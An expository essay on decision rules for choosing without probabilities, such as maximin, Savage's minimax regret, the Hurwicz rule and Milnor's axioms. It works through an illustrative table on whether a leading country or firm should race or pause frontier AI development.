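# Minimax Regret, the Hurwicz Rule and Robust Decision Making When Every Option Risks Catastrophe

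## Decision tables, the maximin rule and why it ties

Decision theory is the study of how to choose between actions when the result depends partly on things outside the chooser's control. Its best-developed branch deals with choices where the chooser knows the chances, as in roulette. In other choices the chances are unknown, and in some of these every available action might end in disaster. A government deciding whether to race to build advanced artificial intelligence or to halt its development may face such a choice.

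Since the 1940s, statisticians, economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing without probabilities. The best known, maximin, compares options by their worst outcomes, so it ties them when they all have the same disaster as their worst outcome. Other rules can still rank such options, including Leonard Savage's minimax regret, Leonid Hurwicz's weighting of best and worst cases, and a simulation method that the American research organisation RAND calls robust decision making. It is less clear whether any of these rules avoids judgments of likelihood.

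### Options, states and payoffs

Decision theorists usually lay out a choice as a table. Each row is an option, meaning a course of action open to the decision maker, and each column is a state, meaning a way the world might be that the choice does not influence. Each cell holds the outcome of that option in that state. Hansson (1994), in *Decision Theory*, uses the example of whether to take an umbrella on a trip. The options are taking it and leaving it, and the states are rain and no rain. The cell for leaving it when it rains, for instance, holds soaked clothes and a light suitcase.

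The textbook term "states of nature" is a little misleading, because the states also include other people's decisions. At an outdoor concert, for example, the listener controls neither the weather nor how well the band plays. Using the table also means assuming that the list of options is complete and that no two can be carried out at once. Hansson acknowledges that real decisions rarely meet these conditions.

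A payoff is a number for how good the outcome of an option is in a state. Hansson's payoffs for the umbrella are these:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 15 | 15 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 18 |

If the traveller knows the chance of rain, they can compare the average payoffs. At 10 per cent, leaving the umbrella averages 16.2 and taking it gives 15, so the traveller leaves it at home. At 50 per cent, leaving it averages only 9, so the traveller takes it.

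Under deep uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but have no agreed probabilities for them. In 1921, the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes independently distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. Keynes's examples of the latter included the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead. Writers still often call this Knightian uncertainty, but they use the related terms inconsistently. Hansson uses "ignorance" to mean having no probabilities at all. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, uses it to mean not even knowing what the outcomes might be. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* has a wider definition, which also covers cases where experts disagree about how the system works or how to value the results. A decision table with agreed payoffs assumes that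 experts agree on both.

People make most decisions with partial knowledge of the probabilities. When Hansson left his umbrella behind one morning, he didn't know the exact probability of rain, but he knew it was between 5 and 99 per cent.

### Dominance and maximin

Dominance compares options without probabilities and causes very little disagreement. *Principles of Choice in Games Against Nature*, a short course page, gives the usual definition, which says that one option dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. The sound umbrella would dominate a leaky one with payoffs of 10 in rain and 15 in dry weather.

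Dominance reasoning is safe only if the choice does not affect which state occurs. Suppose a student reasons that she will either pass or fail, and that in both cases she would rather not have studied. This argument has the form of dominance, but it fails because studying affects whether she passes. The same mistake is easy to make about an arms race, where one side's restraint may change what the other side does.

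When neither option dominates, as with Hansson's umbrella, a rule has to weigh good results in one state against bad results in another. Maximin picks the option whose worst payoff is highest. The worst payoff is 15 with the umbrella and 0 without it, so the traveller takes the umbrella. Hansson credits John von Neumann with the principle, as a strategy against an intelligent opponent. The mathematician Abraham Wald then brought it into statistics, where the decision maker faces an unknown fact instead of an opponent. In his tutorial *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, Sniedovich describes Wald's version as a game in which the decision maker moves first and an imagined player, Nature, answers with whichever state is worst for that move. He stresses that nobody has any information about which states are likelier, only that the true one is on the list.

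Assuming the worst makes sense against an opponent who gains what you lose, but the maximin rule can look needlessly pessimistic when applied to the weather, which has no such motive. In one of Sniedovich's examples, a planner chooses among five levels of protection for a public facility, with five possible disaster scenarios. No protection costs nothing but could leave $16 million of damage, while full protection costs $12 million and prevents all damage. The levels in between have worst-case totals of $15, $14 and $13 million, so a planner who follows Wald's rule buys full protection, even though it is the cheapest choice in only one of the five scenarios. Sniedovich suggests thinking of the extra expense as an insurance premium, which seems fair provided there is a real risk and the protection works against it.

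### The standard example

The choice between racing and pausing fits into the same sort of table. Racing means developing frontier AI, the most capable systems anyone can build, at full speed. Pausing means halting that development for a time. The decision maker is whoever leads the field, which could be a country or a company. There are three states:

- **E**: rushed AI turns out to be safe.
- **H**: rushed AI is catastrophic, and rivals stop if the leader stops.
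- **R**: a reckless rival never stops, and its AI is catastrophic unless the leader's comes first.

| | E | H | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Pausing | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The numbers are invented to show how each rule behaves. A payoff of 0 stands for human extinction or something equivalent to it. Racing does best in E, where the benefits of AI arrive early and pausing only delays them. In H, racing ends in catastrophe, while a pause holds because the rivals join it. In R, a leader who races wins but loses some value in the contest, and a leader who pauses leaves the future to the rival.

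H is worded as "rivals stop if the leader stops" because that is a fact about the rivals' disposition, and it holds or fails before the leader chooses. "Rivals stop" would not be a proper state, because it could depend on what the leader does.

Neither option dominates, because racing is better in E and R and pausing is better in H. If the probabilities were known, racing would have the higher average payoff whenever 40 times the probability of E plus 70 times the probability of R exceeded 60 times the probability of H. If E and R are equally likely, that holds as long as H has a probability below about 48 per cent. Under deep uncertainty nobody can give these probabilities with any authority, so people turn to maximin. But the worst payoff is 0 for both options, in H for racing and in R for pausing, so maximin gives a tie.

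The tie doesn't depend on the particular numbers, because maximin needs only an ordering of the outcomes from worst to best across the whole table. If 0, 60, 70 and 100 are replaced with 0, 1, 2 and 3, racing and pausing still tie at 0. But the change affects which option has the larger lead. On the original scale, pausing leads by 60 in H and racing leads by 40 in E, while on the new scale, pausing leads by 1 in H and racing leads by 2 in E. Rules that work with regret, the shortfall from the best payoff available in a state, therefore need a scale on which the sizes of differences can be compared, as they can on a thermometer. Hansson likewise holds that maximin needs only preferences, while minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule need numerical utilities, so using either rule requires a more specific judgment of how good or bad the outcomes are.

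### Why the tie is so common

People who set out the real stakes arrive at something close to this table. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers a proposed treaty under which governments would stop activities that bring superintelligent AI materially closer. If a government refuses to sign and is wrong, the result is human extinction. If it halts and is wrong, the country forgoes economic, military, scientific and medical benefits, and risks falling behind countries that don't sign or don't comply.

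If the two entries in this list are treated separately, maximin recommends halting, because extinction is worse than falling behind. But the entries interact. If continued development can cause extinction, a country that ignores the treaty can cause it too, and the country that halted would suffer the same catastrophe. Once this possibility, state R, is included, both options have extinction among their possible outcomes.

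Maximin scores each option only by its worst outcome. Extinction is the worst outcome on the scale, so any two options that could each lead to it, even in only one state, get the same score. A single state in which catastrophe happens whatever anyone does would therefore tie every option. The standard example leaves out the obvious candidate, a world where rushed AI is catastrophic and the rival never stops. Adding it would put a 0 in both rows.

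Maximin's choice therefore depends heavily on which states are listed. If we remove R because no rival is that reckless, the worst payoff for pausing rises to 60 and maximin favours pausing. If we remove H instead, racing wins, 70 against 0. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose defence of maximin Sunstein discusses at length, holds that only credible threats should count. That is surely sensible, since otherwise every option would risk every imaginable disaster. But calling a threat credible is already a rough judgment of likelihood, and in this table that judgment determines which option maximin favours. Maximin can do without probabilities only after someone has decided which possibilities are worth listing.

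A tiny difference between the worst outcomes doesn't help much either. If a few survivors made pausing in R worth 1 instead of 0, maximin would recommend pausing, however large the gains from racing in E and R. A rule isn't much of a guide if one point in a hundred can move it from a tie to a definite recommendation.

The reasons for caring about worst cases don't break the tie either. Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, distinguishes ambiguity aversion, where people who lack sharp probabilities decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable, from risk avoidance, where people give more attention to worse scenarios for its own sake. Someone averse to ambiguity could put all the weight on H when judging racing and all of it on R when judging pausing, and would get 0 for both. Someone who attends only to the worst scenario also gets 0 for both.

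### Sunstein's doubts about regulators and the worst case

Sunstein, writing about government regulation, thinks regulators rarely lack probabilities entirely. They can usually give at least a range, which is often enough. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, it should go ahead whatever the odds within that range. Comparing ranges fails when they are so wide that they overlap, as they would for a technology whose harms and benefits could each run from nothing to $900 billion or far more, with extinction as the worst harm.

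He says regulators get into that position with events that are new or happen only once, and with systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee. He tries out 10, 20, 40 and 60 per cent as the probability that AI will do horrific harm within fifty years, and sees no basis for choosing among them. Waiting for better information may help, but delay has drawbacks too, and a regulator would need the missing information to calculate how large they are.

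Some economists deny that people ever face uncertainty without probabilities. Milton Friedman, following Savage, held that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. Sunstein grants that an observer can infer probabilities from people's choices. But he points out that an observer could do the same with his two Labradors, who also make decisions about cars and strangers, and it doesn't follow that the dogs never face real uncertainty. He seems right that inferring such numbers from choices doesn't show that the chooser has grounds for them, but this leaves open whether a consistent chooser can avoid acting as though some number were true.

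Sunstein's case against relying on maximin starts from John Rawls's defense of it for choices where the probabilities are missing, the chooser cares little for gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the rejected options have outcomes one can hardly accept. Gardiner illustrates this with a choice between an option that brings either $100 or a bullet and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Almost everyone would choose the second. Sunstein objects that the example is close to trivial, because choosing the safe option gives up almost nothing. Removing the worst case for AI would mean giving up very large gains in money, health and safety, and a society that spent heavily to remove every hazard of unknown probability might have nothing left for the serious hazards it knows to be likely.

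Sunstein raises another problem with maximin, and it matters most for racing and pausing. The step that eliminates the worst case may create uncertain risks of its own. He doesn't reject the rule entirely, and thinks it makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, when the gains don't differ hugely, and when following the rule doesn't itself bring extremely large losses. The standard example fails the first condition because its worst cases are identical. He concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the chance of catastrophe is unknown and waiting would be imprudent. That is hard to apply to the leader in the table, because racing is the protective measure in R and pausing is the protective measure in H.

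Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, counts runaway AI among the catastrophes whose likelihood is hard to quantify because they have no precedent. He calls maximin "a blunt tool", especially where precaution is expensive, and finds that decision science has no consensus on a replacement.

A better rule would have to rank racing against pausing without assuming that anyone knows the probabilities of E, H and R, so it must use some of the payoffs that maximin ignores. One way is to compare the second-worst payoffs, which would favour racing, 70 to 60. Another is to treat the three states as equally likely, which would also favour racing, but that is an assumption about likelihood, and Sunstein calls it essentially arbitrary. Savage proposed measuring how much the decision maker would lose in each state by having chosen the wrong option.

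## Minimax regret and how it breaks the tie

Decision theorists call this loss "regret". An option's regret in a state is the best payoff available in that state minus the option's own payoff there, so the best option in any state has a regret of 0. The minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest regret across all states is smallest.

If *w*(*c*, *s*) is the payoff of option *c* in state *s*, the formula is

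regret of *c* in *s* = max over *d* of *w*(*d*, *s*) − *w*(*c*, *s*)

where *d* runs over every option on the menu. To apply the rule, find the best payoff in each column, subtract every payoff in the column from it, note the largest result in each row, and choose the row where that number is smallest.

In the standard example, the best payoffs are 100 in E, 60 in H and 70 in R. Subtracting gives these regrets:

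| | E | H | R | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Pausing | 40 | 0 | 70 | 70 |

Minimax regret picks racing, because a leader who races can fall short of the best available result by at most 60, while one who pauses can fall short by as much as 70. This breaks the tie under maximin without using probabilities.

The margin is thin, though, and depends on only two of the numbers. When there are two options, the regret of one is the lead of the other, so the rule selects the option with the biggest lead in any single state. Racing's biggest lead is 70, in R, and pausing's is 60, in H. Racing's lead of 40 in E doesn't affect the result, so the rule would still select racing if the benefits of getting safe AI early shrank to nothing.

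The value of a successful pause matters much more. Suppose a pause in H gave researchers time to make AI safe and governments time to agree on how to share it, so that it was worth 80 instead of 60. Racing's largest regret would rise to 80 while pausing's stayed at 70, so the rule would favor pausing. The recommendation switches once that payoff exceeds 70. Two people can therefore use the same rule, agree about which states are possible, and reach opposite conclusions because one of them places a higher value on the world after a successful pause.

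The probabilities of the states don't affect the minimax regret choice. If everyone thought H had a 90 per cent chance and E and R 5 per cent each, racing would average 8.5 and pausing 57, but racing would still be the minimax regret choice. A leader who knew these probabilities should stop using the rule, because it is meant for people who don't know them.

### Why shared catastrophes drop out

The regret for each 0 in the table is the difference between it and the best payoff the leader could have had in the same state. Catastrophe has a regret of 60 in H, where pausing would have yielded 60, and 70 in R, where racing would have yielded 70.

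In the omitted world where catastrophe comes whatever the leader does, the best available payoff is 0, so neither option has any regret. Adding that column, which would tie every option under maximin, would leave the largest regrets at 60 and 70. Minimax regret counts only the losses that some option would have avoided. (This requires extinction to have a finite payoff, since nobody can sensibly subtract one unlimited loss from another.)

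Savage (1972) illustrates this with a guessing game in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. Three coins are either two pennies and a dime or two dimes and a penny, and a player has to guess whether the odd one out is a penny or a dime. The player pays a tax of 10 if it is a penny and receives a bonus of 20 if it is a dime. A wrong guess costs 8, and inspecting one coin before guessing costs 1. The tax and the bonus are the largest sums in the game, but the player can't affect them, so they cancel when we calculate the regrets, leaving only the inspection fee and the penalty for a wrong guess.

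Maximin, applied to the player's income, gives an odd result here. The worst states are the taxed ones, where the player loses at least 10 whatever happens. The only way to be sure of losing no more than that is to always guess "penny" without inspecting a coin, so a tax that the player can't avoid determines the guess. Minimax regret instead leads the player to inspect a random coin and guess that the odd one is of the other kind. That guess is wrong only when the inspected coin is the odd one, which happens one time in three, so the expected regret is 3⅔ in every state.

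Savage's other example is a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying a new one costs 1. Using it gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it isn't. With no further information, maximin and minimax regret both favour buying a new ladder. Now suppose there is a free test that gives the wrong answer one time in a hundred. If the ladder is defective, following the test does slightly worse on average than buying a new one (−1.09 instead of −1), so maximin still favours throwing away every ladder, including the ones that pass. The largest regret from following the test is 0.09, against 2 for always buying a new ladder, so minimax regret favours using the test. Savage thinks it absurd for a rule to ignore tests however relevant they are, and that seems right.

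### Niehans, Wald and Savage

Savage set out minimax regret in 1951, in a review of Abraham Wald's book *Statistical Decision Functions*. Giocoli's *From Wald to Savage* (2011) recounts that the journal had also asked for an informal introduction to Wald's theory. Wald's rule was to minimize the largest value of negative income, which is equivalent to maximin. Savage replaced negative income with the shortfall from the best income available in each state. The two rules agree when the best available income is 0 in every state. Wald regarded such problems as typical, so Savage had assumed the regret version was Wald's until Wald corrected him.

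The Swiss economist Jürg Niehans (1948) proposed the rule three years before Savage's review, in *Zur Preisbildungen bei ungewissen Erwartungen*, an article about how prices form when expectations are uncertain. Some writers call the rule Savage–Niehans.

Wald never really justified his rule, but Savage tried to justify his own. He thought that a single person always has some probabilities in mind and so doesn't need the rule, but that a group whose members disagree might. Each member estimates how much the group would lose by taking each option, and the group picks the option whose largest estimated loss is smallest. Suppose a government has three advisers, one certain of E, one of H and one of R. The second adviser thinks racing would mean a loss of 60. The first thinks pausing would mean a loss of 40, and the third thinks it would mean a loss of 70. Racing is the compromise, because its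 largest estimated loss is 60, compared with 70 for pausing.

Savage acknowledged weaknesses in the group version. He called it "flagrantly undemocratic" because the number of people who hold an opinion makes no difference. If ninety-nine advisers were certain of H and one was certain of R, the government would still race. Members could also lie about their opinions to influence the decision. Somebody also has to decide which opinions are reasonable enough to include, which again takes a rough judgment of likelihood.

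In the same book, Savage says that the rule cannot be defended categorically. One of his counterexamples is an even-money bet, offered in the early 1950s, that American cars would have stopped using internal combustion engines by 1970. No one could calculate an objective probability for that, and the rule amounts to tossing a coin to decide whether to take the bet. Almost anyone would have seen that it was sensible to bet against it.

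Another counterexample concerns estimating a coin's chance of heads from 100,000 tosses. The usual estimate is the share of tosses that came up heads. Minimizing the largest expected squared error means shading that estimate slightly towards one half. The shaded estimate is at most 0.64 per cent better, and only if the true chance is within about 0.04 of one half. Otherwise the usual estimate is better, sometimes by a lot. Savage prefers the usual estimate because few people would be confident enough that the chance is so close to one half. He objects that the rule ignores this judgment of likelihood, and concludes that it is "at best a rule of thumb".

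His opinion of it continued to fall. Giocoli quotes him as calling the minimax theory of statistics "an acknowledged failure" in 1961, and in his preface to the second edition of *The Foundations of Statistics* he lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of traditional statistics.

But Savage did say that the rule tends to be acceptable when the largest regret of the chosen option is small compared with what the alternatives could lose in states that nobody can dismiss. If a friend then urges you to follow a broker's tip, you can reply that your choice can't lose much and that the friend can't promise the same of the tip. He thought the largest regret was small in such cases mainly because people can often gather evidence easily before they act. In the standard example, however, racing could lose 60 points out of a possible 100 and pausing could lose 70, so a leader who races can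 hardly claim to have limited the damage.

### Regret as a quantity and regret as a feeling

Savage called this quantity "loss". Other people had suggested "regret", but he thought that word was "charged with emotion" and might suggest that decision makers always find out how much they lost by the mistake. Racing in H, for example, may leave nobody alive to find out, but the figure in the table is still 60.

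Economists and psychologists also study regret as a feeling, in theories of how people behave. Imagine a choice between $40 and a coin toss that pays $100 for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. People who take the $40 usually never learn whether they would have won, because no one tosses the coin. If someone will toss it anyway, some people may gamble to avoid learning that they missed $100. But in a decision table, taking the $40 has a regret of $60 if the guess would have been right, whether or not anyone tosses the coin.

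So evidence about how regret feels is little help in deciding whether to follow the rule. In one experiment, commuters who had just missed a train felt less regret than others had predicted. That may be a reason to worry less about missing trains, but it doesn't change the value of catching them. Similarly, a minister might dread being blamed for a failed pause much more than for a failed race. That dread could easily affect the decision, but the figures for H and R don't include it.

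### Manski's case for the rule

Charles Manski, an econometrician at Northwestern University, has defended minimax regret since 2004. He argues that when no option is best in every state, it makes sense to ask how far each could fall short of the best. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, call an option's largest regret its "maximum distance from optimality". Maximin uses the smallest payoff, which mixes the harm done by a bad choice with harm that would have happened anyway.

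The size of the worst possible error can be informative even when the estimate that minimises it is nearly useless. In an American election poll from May 2024, 54.4 per cent of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4 per cent of the people approached had responded. If we assume nothing about the people who didn't respond, Trump's support could have been anywhere between 0.7 and 99.4 per cent. Pollsters get a single figure by assuming that nonrespondents are like respondents, and Manski calls that sort of confidence "incredible certitude". The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint, about 50 per cent, which could be wrong by 49 points. We could narrow the range by limiting how much nonrespondents might differ from respondents, if we had some evidence for the limit.

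Manski and two colleagues proposed using the rule for climate policy in 2021. Several climate models fit the data reasonably well, since there is only one climate history to test them on. With the rule, planners can use all of these models without deciding which is right. A first encounter with superintelligent AI would be harder still, because there would be no history to test models on.

Dominitz and Manski use decision theory to ask what it would mean for a machine to be more intelligent than people, and answer that intelligence lies largely in drawing up a realistic list of states. Someone who leaves out real possibilities may reject an option that deserves consideration, while including every conceivable one may lead them to keep options that a better-informed person would have rejected. Dominitz and Manski don't apply minimax regret to the choice between building superintelligence and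 pausing.

In the standard example, removing R reduces pausing's largest regret to 40, and minimax regret then picks pausing. Removing H leaves two states, and racing is better in both, so it dominates pausing. Adding hopeless states does not change which option minimax regret picks, but leaving out a state that matters can.

The two authors see no sign that the present kind of AI will be better than people at finding credible assumptions to narrow such a list. Their evidence is that machine-learning researchers usually fill gaps in data by assuming that the missing values resemble the observed ones. That is a fair criticism of a common practice, but it doesn't test how well current AI systems question that assumption when asked, so the prediction seems weakly supported. The authors don't say that using minimax regret is more intelligent than using maximin or averaging over probabilities,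 only that it is one reasonable choice among several.

### Whether losses in different states are comparable

Minimax regret favours racing because its maximum regret is 60, compared with 70 for pausing. But the 60 is a loss in H and the 70 is a loss in R, so the comparison assumes that a point is worth the same in both worlds, which a critic could reasonably question. If a point in R were worth only four-fifths of a point in H, the 70 would become 56 and the rule would favour pausing.

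Minimax regret requires the gaps between the options in R and H to be on the same scale, but it doesn't require us to judge whether R is a better world than H overall. Suppose we add 20 to both payoffs in R, because life there is better than we thought whatever the leader does. The regrets don't change, just as the tax didn't change them in the coin game. But maximin now favors pausing, because the worst payoff for pausing rises to 20 while the worst for racing is still 0.

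Ordinary expected value also assumes that a point is worth the same in R and H, since it weighs a lead of 70 in R against a lead of 60 in H after multiplying each by its probability. So the objection, if it works, counts against expected value too. Defenders can add that payoffs belong to outcomes, and that two equally good outcomes should get the same number wherever they occur. A critic who still wants to shrink the 70 is saying that winning the race would be less good than the table shows. That may well be true, but it is a disagreement about the payoffs.

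Vagueness is harder to deal with, because few people could say whether a successful pause is worth 60 or 75. Savage accepts that people can seldom write down their payoffs accurately, but he mentions three situations where this does little harm. Something countable, such as money or lives, may be able to stand in for the payoffs. Rough features of the problem may be enough to settle the answer. Or there may be only two outcomes, success and failure, which we can score as 1 and 0.

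If survival scores 1 and extinction 0, racing scores 1, 0 and 1 in the three states and pausing scores 1, 1 and 0. Both have a largest regret of 1, so minimax regret leaves them tied. It breaks the tie only if someone has judged that one world in which humanity survives is better than another, and by enough to matter.

One could treat the doubtful payoffs as further states. Savage considers a manufacturer of paper napkins who doesn't know how customers will react to different levels of quality. Their reactions can be included in the list of states, but Savage admits that the rule, strictly applied, would then require the manufacturer to stop making napkins. He thinks people in this position have to rely on their own probabilities.

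The same thing happens with the pause. If a successful pause might be worth anything from 50 to 80, only the 80 affects the result, and the rule favors pausing. If winning the race might be worth 90, it favors racing again. The rule favors whichever option has the higher defensible value for success, however unlikely that value is.

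## Why adding an option can reverse a regret verdict

Suppose an adviser proposes a third option, a crash safety programme, which would halt frontier development as a pause does, but would also move the leader's money and researchers into making AI safe. In E its payoff is only 20, because rushed AI would have been safe and most of the effort is wasted. In H its payoff is 95, because the rivals stop too and the programme works. In R its payoff is 0, because the reckless rival carries on.

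The best payoff in H rises from 60 to 95, which changes every regret in that column:

| | E | H | R | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0 | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| Pausing | 40 | 35 | 70 | 70 |
| Crash safety programme | 80 | 0 | 70 | 80 |

Minimax regret picked racing when the only other option was pausing. Adding the programme as a third option makes it pick pausing, even though the payoffs of racing and pausing haven't changed and the leader isn't going to run the programme.

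This reversal violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding an option to a menu should not change the ranking of two options already on it. Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, states the condition in terms of choices, so that someone who would not choose an option from a small menu should not choose it from a larger menu that contains the small one. The leader rejects pausing when the only alternative is racing, but chooses it when the programme is also available.

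The new option doesn't have to be any good overall. Anything that pays more than 70 in H pushes racing's largest regret above 70, so an option worth 71 in H and nothing in E or R would also switch the answer to pausing. By contrast, a cautious form of racing that paid 90, 50 and 60 would leave the regrets of racing and pausing at 60 and 70, because it isn't the best option in any state. (It would win, with a largest regret of 10.)

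Comparing the three options two at a time produces a cycle. Racing beats pausing, with a largest regret of 60 against 70. Pausing beats the programme, 35 against 40, and the programme beats racing, 80 against 95. A committee that chose by knockout rounds could therefore end up with any of the three, depending on which pair it compared first.

Savage wrote that a circle of preferences like this made him uncomfortable in much the same way as a logical contradiction, and that he never found it hard to reverse one of the three preferences. Manski, however, thinks there is a clear case for avoiding such circles only when some options dominate others, and none of these three options dominates another.

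### Milnor's axioms

In the RAND memorandum *Games Against Nature*, the mathematician John Milnor (1951) compared rules of this kind by listing general requirements, or axioms. Later writers mostly use the version he published in 1954.

Maximin, minimax regret, the Hurwicz rule (which scores an option by a weighted average of its best and worst payoffs) and equal weighting of the states all meet five of the axioms. Each rule gives a complete ranking of the options on a given menu, with no cycles. Relabeling or reordering the options or states doesn't change the ranking. An option that is better than another in every state ranks above it. If one option ranks at least as high as another in every table of a sequence whose payoffs converge to those of a final table, it also does so in the final table. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of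 them, doesn't change the ranking.

The rules differ on four others:

| Axiom | Maximin | Minimax regret | Hurwicz rule | Equal weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New option: adding an option doesn't change how the others rank | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Bonus: adding the same amount to every payoff in one state changes nothing | no | yes | no | yes |
| Duplicate state: listing a state twice changes nothing | yes | yes | yes | no |
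| Mixing: if two options tie, tossing a coin between them is at least as good | yes | yes | no | yes |

Maximin fails the bonus axiom because a gain that the leader receives whichever option it picks can change the choice, as with the extra 20 points in R. Equal weighting fails on duplicate states because listing a state twice can also change the choice. In the standard example, racing averages about 57 and pausing 40, but if H is listed twice, the averages become 42.5 and 45. The Hurwicz rule fails the mixing axiom if it gives any weight to the best payoff. Suppose one option pays 100, 0 and 0 and another pays 0, 100 and 0. With equal weight on the best and worst payoffs, each option scores 50, but a coin toss between them pays 50, 50 and 0 on average and scores 25.

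Which failure matters most is partly a matter of taste. TU Delft's *Games Against Nature* (2010), a set of slides for engineers, treats the new-option axiom as particularly important and the duplicate-state axiom as not important at all, and therefore favours equal weighting.

*Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (Maskin, 1979) restates a theorem of Milnor's that any rule meeting the new-option and bonus axioms, along with the basic requirements on ranking, labels and dominance, must be equal weighting. So a rule that meets those basic requirements and keeps minimax regret's good behaviour on bonuses, but doesn't depend on the menu, has to treat every listed state as equally likely, which is the sort of judgment minimax regret was meant to avoid.

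Inventing a new rule doesn't help much either. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves that no rule can combine independence of added options, symmetry between states, indifference to duplicate states, rankings without cycles, and the usual dominance principle, which ranks an option higher if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. He thinks symmetry doesn't assume that the states are equally likely, because maximin and minimax regret both satisfy it but depart from equal weighting in other tables. That seems right, although symmetry does forbid a rule from treating any state as likelier than another.

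### Chernoff's objection and Manski's reply

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised the best-known objection to minimax regret in 1954. He described a case where the rule selects one of four strategies, but selects a different one if a strategy that was not selected becomes unavailable. He considered this very serious, and felt that an "undesirable strategy" should not influence the choice among the others.

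Manski quotes the passage and points out that it is Chernoff's whole argument. Chernoff relied on his intuition and didn't show that people who follow minimax regret end up worse off. Manski thinks advice should help people do well in the choice they actually face. He gives the example of a farmer deciding whether to plant corn, plant soy or leave the land fallow. The farmer wants a good profit from this field, and it doesn't help him to be consistent with what he would have done if the seed merchant had stocked something else.

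This is a good reply for the farmer, because his land and the seed merchant determine his options. It is weaker for a government, whose options depend on what its advisers think to propose.

According to Maskin, Chernoff's own axioms also single out equal weighting. They first appeared in a discussion paper for the Cowles Commission, an economics research body. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) reports that Hurwicz cited that paper as the source of his own axioms. Chernoff later recalled that he held the equal-weighting result back for a few years because he took it to mean that there could be no objective way of doing science.

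An obvious fix is to delete the programme, since the leader won't choose it, and compare the remaining options again. Racing then wins again, but it loses to the programme when the two are compared directly. Nordbrock (1974) tried a more careful fix in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*. His version has all eight properties he wanted from a rational rule, but only in decision problems that satisfy extra conditions, and he gives examples to show that these conditions can't be dropped.

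### Menu dependence as a sign of ambiguity

Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses the failure of independence to define ambiguity, the lack of definite probabilities, in terms of how people choose.

Suppose the leader in the standard example thinks that each state has one chance in three. With two options, racing has an average regret of 20 and pausing about 36.7. Adding the programme raises these to about 31.7 and 48.3, so the gap between them stays the same. This would happen with any probabilities, because an option's average regret is the average of the best payoffs in each state minus the option's own average payoff, and a new option can change only the best payoffs. So if adding an option reverses a leader's ranking of the existing ones, the leader isn't minimising average regret with definite probabilities.

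Most people have some idea of the probabilities but can't state them exactly. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2016) describes a version of minimax regret for this case. The chooser lists every probability distribution that seems acceptable, calculates each option's expected regret under each distribution, and picks the option whose largest expected regret is smallest.

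Suppose the leader will say only that each state has at least a 25 per cent chance, so none can have more than 50 per cent. With all three options available, racing's average regret is highest, at 47.5, when H has a 50 per cent chance. Pausing's is highest, at about 53.8, when R has a 50 per cent chance, and the programme's highest is 57.5. Racing has the lowest of these maximums, so the leader races, as they would without the programme. Adding the programme switches the choice from racing to pausing when the minimum chance given to each state is below 20 per cent, but not when it is above.

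A rough judgment of likelihood would solve the problem in this case, if the leader were willing to make one. Stoye's idea explains what menu dependence reveals about the chooser, but not whether someone without probabilities ought to choose this way.

### When good and bad states have nothing in common

Milnor's axioms also depend on an assumption about which payoffs are possible in each state. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, bring it out with a small table:

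| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 20 |
| A2 | 1 | 10 |

Maximin ranks A2 above A1, because A2's worst payoff is 1 and A1's is 0. But suppose the only possible payoffs are 0 and 1 in state 1 and 10, 20 and 25 in state 2. Every payoff in the bad state is then worse than every payoff in the good state, as might be true of a firm's profits in a recession and a boom. Puppe and Schlag consider a rule that ignores bad states whenever there are good ones and applies maximin to the good ones alone. This rule ranks A1 above A2, and it meets all the axioms Milnor used to single out maximin.

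This is possible because only the symmetry axiom compares payoffs in different states. For example, it can imply that an option paying 10 in one state and 25 in another ranks equally with an option paying 25 in the first and 10 in the second. But this comparison requires both payoffs to be possible in both states. If no payoff can occur in more than one state, the symmetry axiom doesn't determine how a bad state compares with a good one.

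Minimax regret compares options only within a state. In the table, A1 has a largest regret of 1 and A2 has 10, so the rule picks A1, but it would pick A2 if the table's entry of 10 were 19.5. Puppe and Schlag show that the axioms behind the rule nevertheless have the same gap. Without overlap, a rule can satisfy these axioms and still ignore the good states or the bad ones.

For both rules, the gap closes if the best possible payoff in each state is better than the worst possible payoff in every other state. The maximin result also uses an axiom about risks that are the same in every state. The payoff condition often holds in practice, for instance when people can insure themselves across all the states. The standard example satisfies it easily, since payoffs in every state run from 0 to at least 60.

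It fails for a doomed state, where extinction follows whatever anyone does, because the only possible payoff there is 0, which is no better than the worst payoff in H. If the list of states is E, H and a doomed state, maximin ties racing and pausing at 0. But a leader who sets the doomed state aside and applies maximin to E and H will choose pausing, whose worst payoff is 60, over racing, whose worst payoff is 0. This doesn't break any of Milnor's axioms. The axioms would also allow a leader to consider only the doomed state and rank every option equally. Most people would surely set the doomed state aside, since nothing they do matters there, and minimax regret does so automatically.

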